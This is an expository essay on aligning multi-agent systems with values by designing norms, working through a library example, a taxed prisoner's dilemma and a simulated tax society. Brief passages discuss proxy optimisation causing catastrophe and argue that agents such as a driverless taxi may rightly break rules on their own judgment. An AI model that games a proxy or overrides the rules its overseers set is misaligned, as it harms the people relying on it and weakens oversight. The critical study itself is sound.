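# Can values be built into a multi-agent system by writing them as norms?

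## Norms, values and the claim to be tested

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment, where each agent's actions can help or hinder the others. An agent is anything that chooses its actions, whether a program, a robot or a person. In AI research, value alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to behave in keeping with human values. Much of the work on it focuses on the agent itself, for example on the objective it learns to pursue. A smaller body of work, a good part of it from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, leaves the agents as they are and designs the rules of the system in which they act. Under this proposal, a system is aligned to the degree that behaviour under its rules serves the values its designer chose. This use of the term is unusual. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in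 *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and remarked that one definition, based on preferences among norms, seemed far from all the others.

### Norms and values in a lending library

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre illustrate norms with library loans in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, and a library can illustrate the other terms too. Readers borrow books, and some let a software assistant reserve and renew for them. The readers and the assistants are the agents. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action in stated circumstances, or that attaches a consequence to it. Two examples are "return each book within three weeks" and "whoever is late pays a fine and borrows nothing more until the book is back". The normative system is all the norms in force at one time. The agents and the normative system together form a normative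 multi-agent system.

A value is a more general standard, such as equal access to books. One can use it to judge the loan period, the fine or the opening hours, and apply it to schools and hospitals as well. Nearly all of this literature relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes values from norms by this generality. Schwartz (2022) explains in *Understanding values* that norms usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, and that values go beyond them.

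The literature on norms borrows only part of Schwartz's theory. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, adopt four features: values are beliefs or concepts, they transcend particular situations, they refer to desirable goals, and they serve as criteria for judging. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, add that each society adopts a finite set of values, ranks them by importance and designs norms to suit, while each person has their own set and ranking. A set of values with its ranking is called a value system. This literature leaves out much of Schwartz's psychology, including the tie between values and feeling. It also mostly leaves out his list of ten basic values, which includes power, security and benevolence. Montes and Sierra's main example uses equality and fairness, and neither is the name of a value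 on that list. The borrowed parts of the theory explain what values do but leave open which values a designer should pick.

Someone has to decide what a value means in a particular setting before anyone can compute with it. Montes and Sierra give the example of equality, which can mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting the chores evenly at home. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a mutual-aid community in which fairness means that members do not ask for significantly more help than they volunteer. They suggest capping a member's requests for help at 125 per cent of the number of times that member has given help. For the library, suppose that equal access means short waits for reserved books. Let w be the share of readers with a reservation who wait longer than a month. The formula f = 1 − 2w then gives 1 when nobody waits that long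 and −1 when everybody does. A formula like this is called a value function, and Montes and Sierra use the same scale from −1 to 1.

### Where norms come from, and what backs them

Readers in most libraries lower their voices even where no sign tells them to. This is a convention, a pattern that spreads among agents without anyone prescribing it. The three-week limit is a prescribed norm because an authority wrote it. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, in *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, find the same division in the research, where prescribed norms are usually explicit and emergent ones implicit. Studies of emergence typically count a norm as established once a set percentage of the agents follow it, according to *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020). Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, also mention a middle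 route, in which agents negotiate their norms.

The proposal to align a system through its norms concerns prescribed norms, since those are the ones a designer can choose. But conventions persist alongside them. If a library strictly limits renewals, for example, readers may start passing books among themselves. Grossi and colleagues warn that introducing norms can change behaviour in unexpected ways.

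A designer also has to decide whether to regiment a norm or enforce it. Agents cannot break a regimented norm, because the system makes the forbidden action impossible. They can break an enforced norm, but violations are detected and sanctioned. A library can regiment the loan period of an e-book by making the file stop opening after three weeks, but it has to enforce the loan period of a printed book. Grossi and colleagues distinguish the two in game-theoretic terms, with enforcement making a violation irrational rather than impossible.

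Suppose that keeping a library book too long is worth 1 to a reader and returning it on time is worth 0. Regimentation makes it impossible to keep the book too long, whereas enforcement leaves that option open but lowers its worth. If the library notices a late book with probability p and charges a fine F, keeping the book is worth 1 − pF on average, so a reader who cares only about that average will return it on time if pF exceeds 1. If the library notices one late book in four, the fine has to be above 4.

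Montes and Sierra treat a regimented norm as the extreme case of an enforced one, in which detection is certain. This seems slightly too strong, because certain detection amounts to regimentation only where the sanction also outweighs the gain. With p = 1 and F = 0.5, a reader who keeps the book and pays the fine still comes out ahead by 0.5, and has in effect bought an extension. Raising the fine without limit would not solve the problem, because a reader who already owes more than they could ever pay has no reason left to return a second late book. Grossi and colleagues advise against very high sanctions on much the same grounds.

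Regimentation makes a system more predictable and seems safer. The usual argument against it is that whoever writes the rule cannot foresee every circumstance. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. A taxi with a hard cap on its speed could not. They also say it is tempting to replace norms with hard constraints whenever an activity moves online, because it is easy there, and they argue that this can infringe people's rights and make society less safe.

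The disagreement extends to the definitions. Boella and colleagues require that agents in a normative multi-agent system be able to decide whether to follow the norms, which would exclude a system whose norms are all regimented. Montes and Sierra accept regimented norms, and most work on values needs this broader usage.

### From robot traffic to human values

The field began with the problem of keeping robots from colliding. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, where members of the department would each program their own. No single programmer could write the code for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. They proposed "social laws", such as keeping to the right of the path. When every programmer obeys the law and can count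 on the others to do the same, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller.

They also showed that a law can be safe but inefficient. Their first traffic law makes all robots follow one fixed loop through every square of a grid. The robots never collide and all eventually arrive, but on a ten-by-ten grid a robot needs 99 moves to return to the square it has just left. Their second law, for robots that can sense a neighbour one square away, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot came first. Robots can then plan routes close to the shortest. Both laws prevent collisions only if every programmer complies. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method handles every large case in reasonable time.

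In the 2000s researchers extended the idea to markets and other organisations, under the name "electronic institutions". *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software that sits between the agents and applies the institution's rules to whatever they try to do. The standard example is a Spanish fish market. In the version in *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012), buyers register before they bid and sellers deliver their fish before the auction, but each agent decides when to speak and what to say. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) objected that most early systems of this kind mainly constrained behaviour and so severely limited the agents' autonomy.

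All this served coordination and orderly trade. Values entered the field through work on how agents reason. In 2009 Bench-Capon and Atkinson presented a model of persuasion in which an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. In 2017 Cranefield and colleagues published a method for software agents to choose among their plans according to their values. Researchers began using norms to build moral values into whole systems more recently. In 2018 Serramià and colleagues chose norms according to the values they support. Sierra and colleagues then proposed a way to measure how well a norm serves a value.

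### Why regulate the system and not the agents

The main reason is limited access to the agents. Montes and Sierra point out that methods for building values into an agent's reasoning assume complete access to its inner workings, and the host of a platform often did not build the agents that use it. In an open system, as d'Inverno and colleagues describe it, the components are unknown in advance, they come and go, and none can inspect another's inner workings. The library is in this position because it did not write its readers' assistants, cannot inspect or retrain them, and may encounter new ones at any time. But it does control the loan period, the fines and the terms on which an assistant may use the catalogue. Shoham and Tennenholtz had a related reason, which was to avoid reprogramming every robot in a building each time another arrives.

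Sierra and colleagues argue that because norms govern behaviour, a system's alignment with a value depends on the norms it follows. Osman and d'Inverno write that, as a result, proposals for assessing a multi-agent system have been reduced to assessing its norms.

The argument from access shows that norms are what the host can change, but not that norms settle what happens. Montes and Sierra write that each change in the system depends on the norms and on how the agents make decisions. Suppose two libraries have identical rules. In one, the assistants reserve a book when their reader asks for it. In the other, they reserve fifty popular titles in advance. The second library will have long queues and a low score for equal access, even though its norms are the same. A norm therefore has a degree of alignment only relative to some population of agents, real or assumed.

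### The claim and its four conditions

Montes and Sierra state the claim as an optimisation problem:

$$N^* = \arg\max_{N \in \mathcal{N}} \mathrm{Algn}(N, V)$$

Here V is the set of chosen values and 𝒩 is the space of candidate normative systems. Algn(N, V) is the alignment of the normative system N with those values, roughly the average score that the value functions assign to the state the system ends up in under N. The solution N* is the normative system with the highest alignment. Computing it automatically is a form of norm synthesis. If V contains several values, the designer also needs an aggregation rule to combine their scores into one.

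The librarian might allow loan periods from one to six weeks, fines of up to a euro a day and between one and twenty reservations per reader. Each combination is one N. The librarian simulates a year of lending under each, computes f = 1 − 2w at the end, and adopts the combination that scores best. For this to deliver a library that really offers equal access, and is a good library in other respects, four things have to be true:

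1. The designer chose the right values.
2. The value functions capture those values.
3. The available norms include good ones.
4. The agents behave under the norms as the designer assumed.

The values are chosen before any computing, and a mistake in that choice does not show in the result. Suppose one possible rule is to post the names of late readers at the entrance. Books might come back sooner, and f would rise. Readers would lose some privacy, but privacy is not in V, so the result would not reflect that loss. People also differ in what they value. Osman and d'Inverno treat both identifying values and moving from individual to collective values as unsolved problems, and they distrust fixed lists because values shift over time.

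A value function can fail even when everybody agrees on the value. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) names the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index as measures of income inequality and adds that there are many more, so a designer who wants equality must still decide what to maximise. Montes and Sierra leave that decision wholly to the designer. The library's formula has an obvious flaw. If the rules may also bar reservations for popular titles, barring those reservations raises the score towards 1, because hardly anyone can join a queue and so hardly anyone waits more than a month. Access to those books then depends on who happens to be at the shelf.

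The search covers only the norms the designer wrote down. If the queues exist because the library owns one copy of each book, there may be no mix of loan periods and fines that shortens them enough, and a rule to buy a second copy once ten readers are waiting is outside 𝒩. The formula still returns the best available option, even if every option is poor. A low score reveals this failure, but it does not reveal a badly chosen value or a value function that does not fully capture the value.

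The last condition is the old proviso about robot programmers in a new setting. Simulating a year of lending requires a model of how readers and assistants respond to a fine, and if the model is wrong, the computed alignment does not describe the real readers and assistants. Where regimentation is available, as with e-books, it removes part of the problem, but it does not stop assistants from hoarding reservations within the rules. Boella and colleagues report Davidsson and Johansson's conclusion that the more open an artificial society is, the more it has to rely on the owners and designers of the agents for behaviour that follows the norms. In the library, those would be the readers and the firms that sell the assistants. This is awkward because the case for working through norms started from the premise that the library cannot control how those firms build the assistants.

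## A prisoner's dilemma with taxes

Sierra and colleagues tried their measure of alignment on a two-player game with three possible tax rules. The game is small enough to check by hand, so one can separate the effect of the norms on the result from the effects of the value formula and the assumptions about the players.

### How the measure works

The model represents the world as a set of states. An action moves the world from one state to another in a transition, and a chain of transitions is a path. A norm changes which state an action leads to. Without taxes, a person who has x and receives a salary ends up with x plus the salary. Under a 20 per cent income tax, the same action leaves the person with x plus 0.8 times the salary.

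The model represents a value as a preference between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s based on that value, with 0 for indifference. Each preference belongs to a single agent, but the model also allows averages over several values or several people. Preferences must depend on properties of the states that are relevant to the value. For example, someone who values equality between women and men should care whether both earn the same, not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

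The alignment of a norm is the average preference per transition, over all the paths that are possible under the norm. There are usually too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues draw k of them at random, each with l transitions:

$$\mathrm{Algn}(n,v)=\frac{1}{k\,l}\sum_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathrm{Prf}_v(s_{i-1},s_i)$$

Here sᵢ is the state after the i-th transition of path p. A positive result means that norm n tends to lead towards states the agent prefers. One compares two norms by subtracting one alignment from the other. For the game, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds each.

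### The game and the three norms

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In Sierra and colleagues' version, players α and β repeat the game and each accumulates gains, so a state is a pair (x, y) of their totals.

The first norm is to have no tax. The second is an incremental tax, which takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The third takes one third of every gain. What the players keep from one round, with α's amount first, is as follows:

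| Moves | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Nobody can evade these taxes, so the norms are regimented. The revenue leaves the game, since the model has no public purse.

### Four readings of equality

Sierra and colleagues wrote four preference functions for equality, which are easier to read with two abbreviations. Let D be the gap between the players' totals, x for α and y for β, as a share of the larger total, |x − y| / max(x, y), and let D′ be the same quantity after the round. Let g_α be the share of α's new total that α earned in the latest round, (x′ − x) / x′, and define g_β likewise for β. In most runs, one player always made the same move while the other chose at random, and the last column gives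 the results of those runs.

| Reading, from α's side | Preference | Best norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More equality is better | $D-D'$ | Incremental tax in every case |
| 2. More equality is better, provided α does not lose | $(1-D')\,g_\alpha$ | Incremental tax if β always defects, otherwise a tie |
| 3. More gain for α is better, provided equality does not fall | $\tfrac12 g_\alpha-\tfrac12 g_\beta$ | Incremental tax if β always defects, otherwise a tie |
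| 4. More gain for α is better, whatever happens to equality | $g_\alpha$ | No tax if α always cooperates; a tie if β always cooperates |

When both players chose at random, Sierra and colleagues report a tie between the three norms under every reading.

The fourth reading is equality in name only. The subtler problem with the second and third is that their formulas, though only one line long, do not match their descriptions. Suppose both players have 6 and α alone defects, which takes them to (15, 6) without a tax. Equality has clearly fallen, from no gap to a gap of 60 per cent. Yet the third formula gives this step +0.3, and gives 0 to the alternative in which both cooperate again and reach (12, 12). A designer who used it to promote equality would be promoting exploitation. The second formula ranks mutual cooperation higher, at 0.5, but it still gives the exploiting move a positive score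 of 0.24.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to this risk of misspecification in hand-written formulas. They propose learning the scoring function from comparisons between courses of action and from observed behaviour, and tried this in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The designer still has to name the relevant values beforehand. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because many scoring functions can explain the same choices. For example, a player who keeps defecting against a constant defector could be seeking equality or personal gain.

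### One path worked by hand

Only the first reading is plainly about equality. In a hypothetical game to which it applies, both players start with nothing and cooperate in the first round, and only β defects in the second.

The first round leaves the players equal, so it contributes 0. In the second round, without a tax, the totals go from (6, 6) to (6, 15). The gap grows from zero to 9/15 of the richer player's total, so the preference for this step is −0.6. Under the one-third tax the totals go from (4, 4) to (4, 10), and the preference is −6/10, again −0.6. Under the incremental tax they go from (3, 3) to (3, 7), and the preference is −4/7, or about −0.57. The averages over the two rounds are −0.3, −0.3 and about −0.29.

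The one-third tax has no effect on the score because it multiplies every amount by two thirds and D is a ratio. This holds for any sequence of moves and for the other three readings, which also consist of ratios. Yet under the fourth reading, with α always cooperating, Sierra and colleagues rank the absence of tax above the one-third tax, and the one-third tax above the incremental one. The printed formula cannot produce this order if the players start with nothing. It could if they started with some money, but the paper does not specify a starting state.

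For the first reading one can go further and show that the incremental tax never does worse than no tax, as long as the players make the same moves under both. Let a be the number of rounds in which only α defects, b the number in which only β does, c the number in which both cooperate and d the number in which both defect. The gap at the end of the path is then

$$D_{\text{no tax}}=\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)+\tfrac23 c+\tfrac13 d}\qquad D_{\text{incremental}}=\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)+\tfrac34 c+\tfrac34 d}$$

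The second denominator is at least as large as the first, so the second gap is no larger than the first. This is because a lone defector keeps 9 without the tax, compared with rewards of 6 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. Under the incremental tax, a lone defector keeps 4, and the other two rewards are both 3.

The advantage can be very small, though. Under the first reading, each round counts as the change in the gap, so the changes along a path add up to the final gap. Over ten rounds, the alignment is minus one tenth of that gap, so it lies between −0.1 and 0, where 0 is the best possible score. With one player's move fixed, there are only 1,024 paths, so one can calculate the averages exactly without sampling. If α always cooperates and β chooses at random, the alignment is −0.0590 without a tax and −0.0564 with the incremental tax. If α always defects, the figures are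 −0.0730 and −0.0564.

Sierra and colleagues report a tie between norms when both players choose at random, which is puzzling because their formula gives roughly −0.028 without a tax and −0.023 with the incremental one. This difference is larger than the one in the case where α always cooperates, which they count as a win for the incremental tax, and they give no threshold for a tie. They explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society, in which no norm can improve much on the others. Random play is egalitarian on average over many games, but one player finishes ahead in about 82 per cent of ten-round games. Their main finding for the first reading therefore still holds, slightly more widely than they report, but some of the other rankings are hard to reproduce from the formulas.

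### Later versions of the measure

A measure that averages changes gives a score of 0 to a society that begins very unequal and stays that way, and also to one that begins equal and stays equal. This isn't a problem when a designer compares norms from the same starting point, but the score is misleading on its own.

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, kept the game and its payoffs, set the start at (0, 0), and scored the state after each round instead of the change. They based the score on the Gini index, and for two players it comes to

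$$\mathrm{Prf}=1-2\,\frac{|x'-y'|}{x'+y'}$$

The score ranges from −1, when one player has everything, to 1, when there is perfect equality. In the worked path, the second round scores 0.14 without a tax and 0.2 with the incremental tax, so the order of the norms stays the same. In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra scored only the final state, but they mention the alternatives of taking the average or the minimum over all the states along the path. The choice matters for values such as safety, where a good final state does not make up for an earlier disaster.

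In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate the original measure in terms of Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. They average within each path first and then across paths, which changes the result only when paths have different lengths. In their example, a driverless car follows one of two norms, either always driving slowly or driving fast when it is safe. The slow norm scores 0 for safety because the car stays in the safe state, and the fast norm scores about −0.22.

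The example also shows a drawback of treating all paths as equally likely. Barez and Torr give a slow car a 0.9 probability of remaining safe, but their calculation for the slow norm leaves out the other 0.1 because their formula doesn't account for such probabilities. They acknowledge that equal likelihood is a simplification, and they list further limits: the model assumes that each action has one certain result, nobody can enumerate all the paths in a large system, and the measure has not been tested empirically.

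### What the players do

None of these versions specifies how the players behave, and in the tax game their behaviour matters more than the choice of formula. Sierra and colleagues start from the view that norms work through incentives, encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. In their example, however, the players' choices do not respond to the tax. A player who picks at random does so whether defection earns 9 or 4. They measured how each tax changes the accounts after the moves, which leaves out the main way a norm would ordinarily promote a value.

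Suppose instead that each player picks whatever earns more in the current round. Defection earns more under all three norms. Against a cooperator, it brings 9 instead of 6 without a tax, 4 instead of 3 under the incremental tax, and 6 instead of 4 under the one-third tax. Against a defector, cooperation always brings 0. Both players therefore always defect, their totals are equal, and every norm gets the best possible score for equality. The incremental tax loses its advantage, although the rules and the value are unchanged.

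The ranking can even reverse if behaviour differs between norms. In a repeated game, two players may keep cooperating because they expect to lose the other's cooperation if they defect. Without a tax, that loss matters because mutual cooperation pays 6 per round and mutual defection pays 3. Under the incremental tax both pay 3, so the players no longer have this reason to cooperate. Suppose the untaxed players always cooperate, while under the tax β defects in about half the rounds and α keeps cooperating. The untaxed game then scores 0 for equality and the taxed game about −0.056. Whether real players would react this way is an empirical question, but the proof that the incremental tax never does worse assumes that they would not.

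In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra varied the players' strategies and left taxes for future work. They sampled 10,000 paths of ten rounds each. They call a pair of strategies an alignment equilibrium if neither player can raise their own alignment score by changing strategy alone. When both players care about equality and cooperate with some fixed probability, every pair with equal probabilities is an equilibrium. Two players who always defect score a perfect 1, and so do two who always cooperate. Montes and Sierra remark that players therefore have a reason to match each other but no reason to cooperate more.

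The outcome is worse when α values personal gain and β values equality. α scores earnings of 0, 3, 6 and 9 as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. α does best by defecting in every round, and β then does best by matching α, so both defect forever. If both switched to cooperation, α's score would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 and β's would stay at 1, but neither player can bring about that change alone.

The result changes again with the available strategies, even when the payoffs and the value stay the same. When α could choose between tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and two other simple rules that react to the previous round, the only equilibrium between players who both cared about equality was lasting cooperation. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, makes the general point that agents with aligned values can still form a system that is not aligned, because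 of the game they are in. The random player of the tax game seems a poor model of agents that pursue goals.

### What the tax costs

The incremental tax also halves the joint payoff of mutual cooperation, from 12 to 6, which is no better than mutual defection. Each player still gets more by defecting, although the gain from defecting against a cooperator shrinks from 3 to 1. The usual reason for intervening in a prisoner's dilemma is to help the players reach the outcome that is better for both, but this norm removes that outcome. The score reflects none of this because equality was the only value included.

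The loss in earnings is large compared with the gain in equality. For example, when α always cooperates and β defects half the time, the players together earn an average of 105 over ten rounds without a tax and 50 with the incremental tax. The average final gap falls from 59.0 to 56.4 per cent of the richer player's total. β's average earnings drop from 75 to 35. α is the poorer player, whom more equality might be meant to help, but its average earnings also drop, from 30 to 15.

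Philosophers call this kind of problem the levelling down objection, which Parfit raised against egalitarianism in *Equality or Priority?* (1991). The objection is that it is absurd to call a change better in any respect if it only makes the better-off lose something. Some egalitarians accept that such a change is better for equality, but reply that equality is one value among several, so the change can still be worse overall. A designer can give that reply only if the calculation also includes the other values. Under the first reading alone, a norm that makes both players poorer counts as an improvement whenever it narrows the relative gap.

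The designer could add total earnings as a second value and weight it against equality. In this game, though, a better norm would avoid most of the conflict between the two. Suppose the incremental tax stays as it is and the players share the revenue equally. When both cooperate, each pays 3 and gets 3 back, so both keep 6. When β alone defects, β pays 5 and each player receives 2.5, which leaves α with 2.5 and β with 6.5. On the worked path, the totals go from (6, 6) to (8.5, 12.5). The final gap is 32 per cent, compared with 57 per cent under the incremental tax alone and 60 per cent without a tax. The dilemma remains, because a player still earns 0.5 more by defecting, whether the other cooperates or defects. But on this path the norm produces more equality than any of the three that Sierra and colleagues compared, without reducing total earnings, and comparing only those three could not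 have found it.

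## A simulated tax society and the search for the best norms

Norm synthesis can replace a short list of ready-made taxes with an automatic search through many candidates. Early work, such as Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws, aimed only to avoid conflict, and designers fixed the norms before the system started. Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, describes a later method, IRON, which runs alongside the agents. When IRON detects a conflict, it generates a restriction that would have prevented the conflict, then generalises its rules to avoid redundant ones. Finding a useful traffic law is NP-complete, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports a proof that the same is true of finding even one conditional norm that correctly classifies records of behaviour.

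Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, searched for norms that promote values. Their test case was a simulated society with taxes, which they analysed further in 2022. They ran the norms in a simulation and scored the outcome, whereas Serramià and colleagues had relied on a given judgement of which values each norm supports.

### Two hundred agents and four norms

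The society has 200 agents, and each starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. In every round the model ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to skip their taxes. The other 190 always pay. Taxes and fines go into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and then returns in full to the agents, evaders included. Four norms govern this cycle:

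- **Tax rates.** Each group pays a set share of its members' wealth per round.
- **Redistribution.** Each group receives a set share of the fund, which its members split equally.
- **Detection.** The authority catches each evader with a set probability, at most 50 per cent. The cap stands for the difficulty of real tax enforcement.
- **Fine.** A caught evader pays the tax plus a surcharge of at most 100 per cent, but never more than it owns.

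Each normative system in this example is a choice of 12 numbers: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, one probability and one surcharge. By the usual distinction between regimented and enforced norms, the duty to pay tax is enforced, because evaders can break it. Montes and Sierra nonetheless call the norms in this example regimented.

### The two formulas

For equality, Montes and Sierra again use the Gini index, which is the average difference in wealth between two agents divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone owns the same and close to 1 when one agent owns everything. Fairness, in their model, means that evaders end up poor. If GI is the Gini index and P is the share of evaders who finish in the poorest group, the value functions are

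$$f_{\text{eq}}=1-2\,GI \qquad\qquad f_{\text{fair}}=2P-1$$

Montes and Sierra compute an alignment from the final states of 500 simulated runs, each ten rounds long.

Without taxes nobody's wealth changes, and Montes and Sierra report an alignment of 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. Simple calculations give nearly the same scores. When wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the Gini index is about one third, which gives an equality score of about 0.33. By chance, a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth of society, which gives a fairness score of 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. The unregulated society therefore starts with a positive score for equality, and the two baselines are not comparable.

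### How the search works

Nobody has a formula that turns the 12 numbers directly into an alignment, so methods that follow a gradient uphill are hard to apply. Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the score of each candidate:

1. Draw 100 normative systems at random.
2. Simulate each one 500 times for ten rounds and average the final scores.
3. Pick two systems at random and keep the better one as a parent. Do the same again for a second parent.
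4. Produce new systems whose numbers lie between those of the parents or slightly outside them. With the setting used here, parents with fines of 40 and 60 per cent can have offspring with fines between 35 and 65. Adjust the shares of the fund so that they add up to 100 per cent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is a full new generation, then replace its five worst members with the five best of the old one, so that the best score is never lost.
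6. Stop when a system scores above 0.9, when 50 generations have brought no improvement, or after 500 generations.

Each generation takes 50,000 simulated runs. Both searches ended above 0.9, and the "optimal" system each returned was the first one good enough to stop at, so a longer search might have found a better one. It would be a mistake to read much into details such as a tax rate of 35 per cent for the fourth group and 27 per cent for the richest.

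### What the search found

| | Equality norms | Fairness norms |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest group to richest | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment without norms | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Alignment with these norms | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The two systems treat people very differently, even though their scores look equally good. The difference is clearest when we follow the average member of each group through one round. For simplicity, we assume that everyone pays and that the groups stay fixed until the round ends.

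| Group at the start | Wealth before | After one round, equality norms | After one round, fairness norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| Second | 30 | 38 | 54 |
| Middle | 50 | 51 | 92 |
| Fourth | 70 | 65 | 54 |
| Richest | 90 | 76 | 44 |

Under the equality norms, the gap between the richest and poorest groups shrinks from 80 to 52, then to about 31 after a second round. Montes and Sierra describe these norms as a compromise that moves enough money to narrow the distribution without making rich and poor swap places.

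The fairness norms make agents swap places. The middle group jumps to the top, and the richest group falls below the second-poorest. When the model ranks the agents again, the new rich pay 66 per cent and drop to about 44 in turn. Montes and Sierra explain that undetected evaders tend to rise into the upper groups, so the norms take a lot from those groups and give it to the middle, where most agents obey the law. The fine rate is not especially large, as they point out, but it applies to very high taxes. If the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, as their description suggests, an evader caught in the richest group owes 1.56 × 66 per cent, or 103 per cent of its wealth. It is left with only its payout from the fund, about 13, which puts it among the poorest. There it pays almost no tax and receives almost nothing, so it has no way back up. Over ten rounds, an evader has a 99.7 per cent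 chance of being caught at least once.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

In the run that Montes and Sierra plot for the equality norms, most evaders finish as the richest agents in the society. This is because, with a 44 per cent chance of detection and a 61 per cent fine, an evader pays on average 0.44 × 1.61, or 71 per cent, of what an honest agent pays. The luckiest pay nothing for several rounds. Those caught recently can drop to the bottom, and on average 36 per cent of evaders finish in the poorest group, which gives a fairness score of −0.28.

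The evaders' wealth hardly lowers the equality score, because evaders are only 5 per cent of the population. Suppose each of the 190 honest agents owns 100 and each of the ten evaders owns 154. The Gini index is then 0.025 and the score is 0.95, the same score the search achieved. The index also stays the same if any two agents exchange their wealth, so the score doesn't depend on whether the rich are honest. Montes and Sierra say that the evaders' wealth "clearly goes against our sense" of what a fair tax code should produce.

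The equality formula doesn't seem to be at fault here. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, the society did become much more equal, and the complaint is about fairness, which the designer left out of that search. The mistake seems to be that the designer didn't choose all the relevant values. The fairness result is harder to excuse, because there the fairness formula itself fails to capture fairness.

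Under the fairness norms, many agents who always paid their taxes become poorer, and Montes and Sierra report that most honest agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range. No money leaves the model, and the fund grows, so other agents must have gained what these agents lost. The honest agents who start in the poorest group, about 38 of its 40 members, also do badly. After one round they all own less than 23, while every honest agent from the other groups owns more than 40. From then on they gain only about 3 a round, because the norms that keep caught evaders poor apply to everyone in the group. Few people would call this fair, but the formula measures only the evaders' positions. Honest agents could lose half their wealth or change places every round without affecting the score, as long as the evaders finish in the bottom fifth.

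Montes and Sierra call their value functions "proxies", and the results are an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to stop being one when people optimise for it. Whether optimising a proxy does harm depends on the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the true goal, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes. As extreme gaps become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, strong optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also shows that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can use a proxy to improve on the status quo.

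The tax search is a weak optimiser by this standard because it can adjust only 12 bounded numbers. This limits how good the norms can be, and probably also how bad a flawed value function can make them. A designer who widens the search to include better norms will therefore probably need better value functions too.

Two design choices make the problem worse. The first is to score only the final state. Montes and Sierra defend this as the view of a policy-maker with long-term targets, who cares where the society ends up and not how it got there. Under the fairness norms, however, honest agents gain and lose half their wealth from one round to the next along the way. Averaging the scores along the path would not help, because the fairness score does not depend on what honest agents own.

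The second is that the designer supplies the value functions. Montes and Sierra chose this because it gives the designer complete control over what a value means, and they leave deriving such functions automatically to future work. They expect designers to inspect the result, revise the norms or the formulas, and search again until they are satisfied. This is reasonable for a toy society, where a single plot shows who became rich, but it relies on someone noticing the problem, which in this case could not be detected from the score.

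### How much each norm contributes

To help with that inspection, Montes and Sierra measure how much each norm adds to the alignment. They borrow the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Imagine introducing the four norms one at a time. Each raises or lowers the alignment when it arrives, but by how much depends on which norms are already there. A fine, for example, does nothing until somebody catches an evader. The Shapley value of a norm is its average effect over all possible orders of arrival, of which there are 24 for four norms:

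$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{Algn}\big(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big)-\mathrm{Algn}\big(S_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is an order of arrival and S_π(i) is the set of norms that arrive before norm i. A norm that has not yet arrived is set to its baseline. The baseline is zero for taxes, detection and fines, and an equal split among the five groups for the fund.

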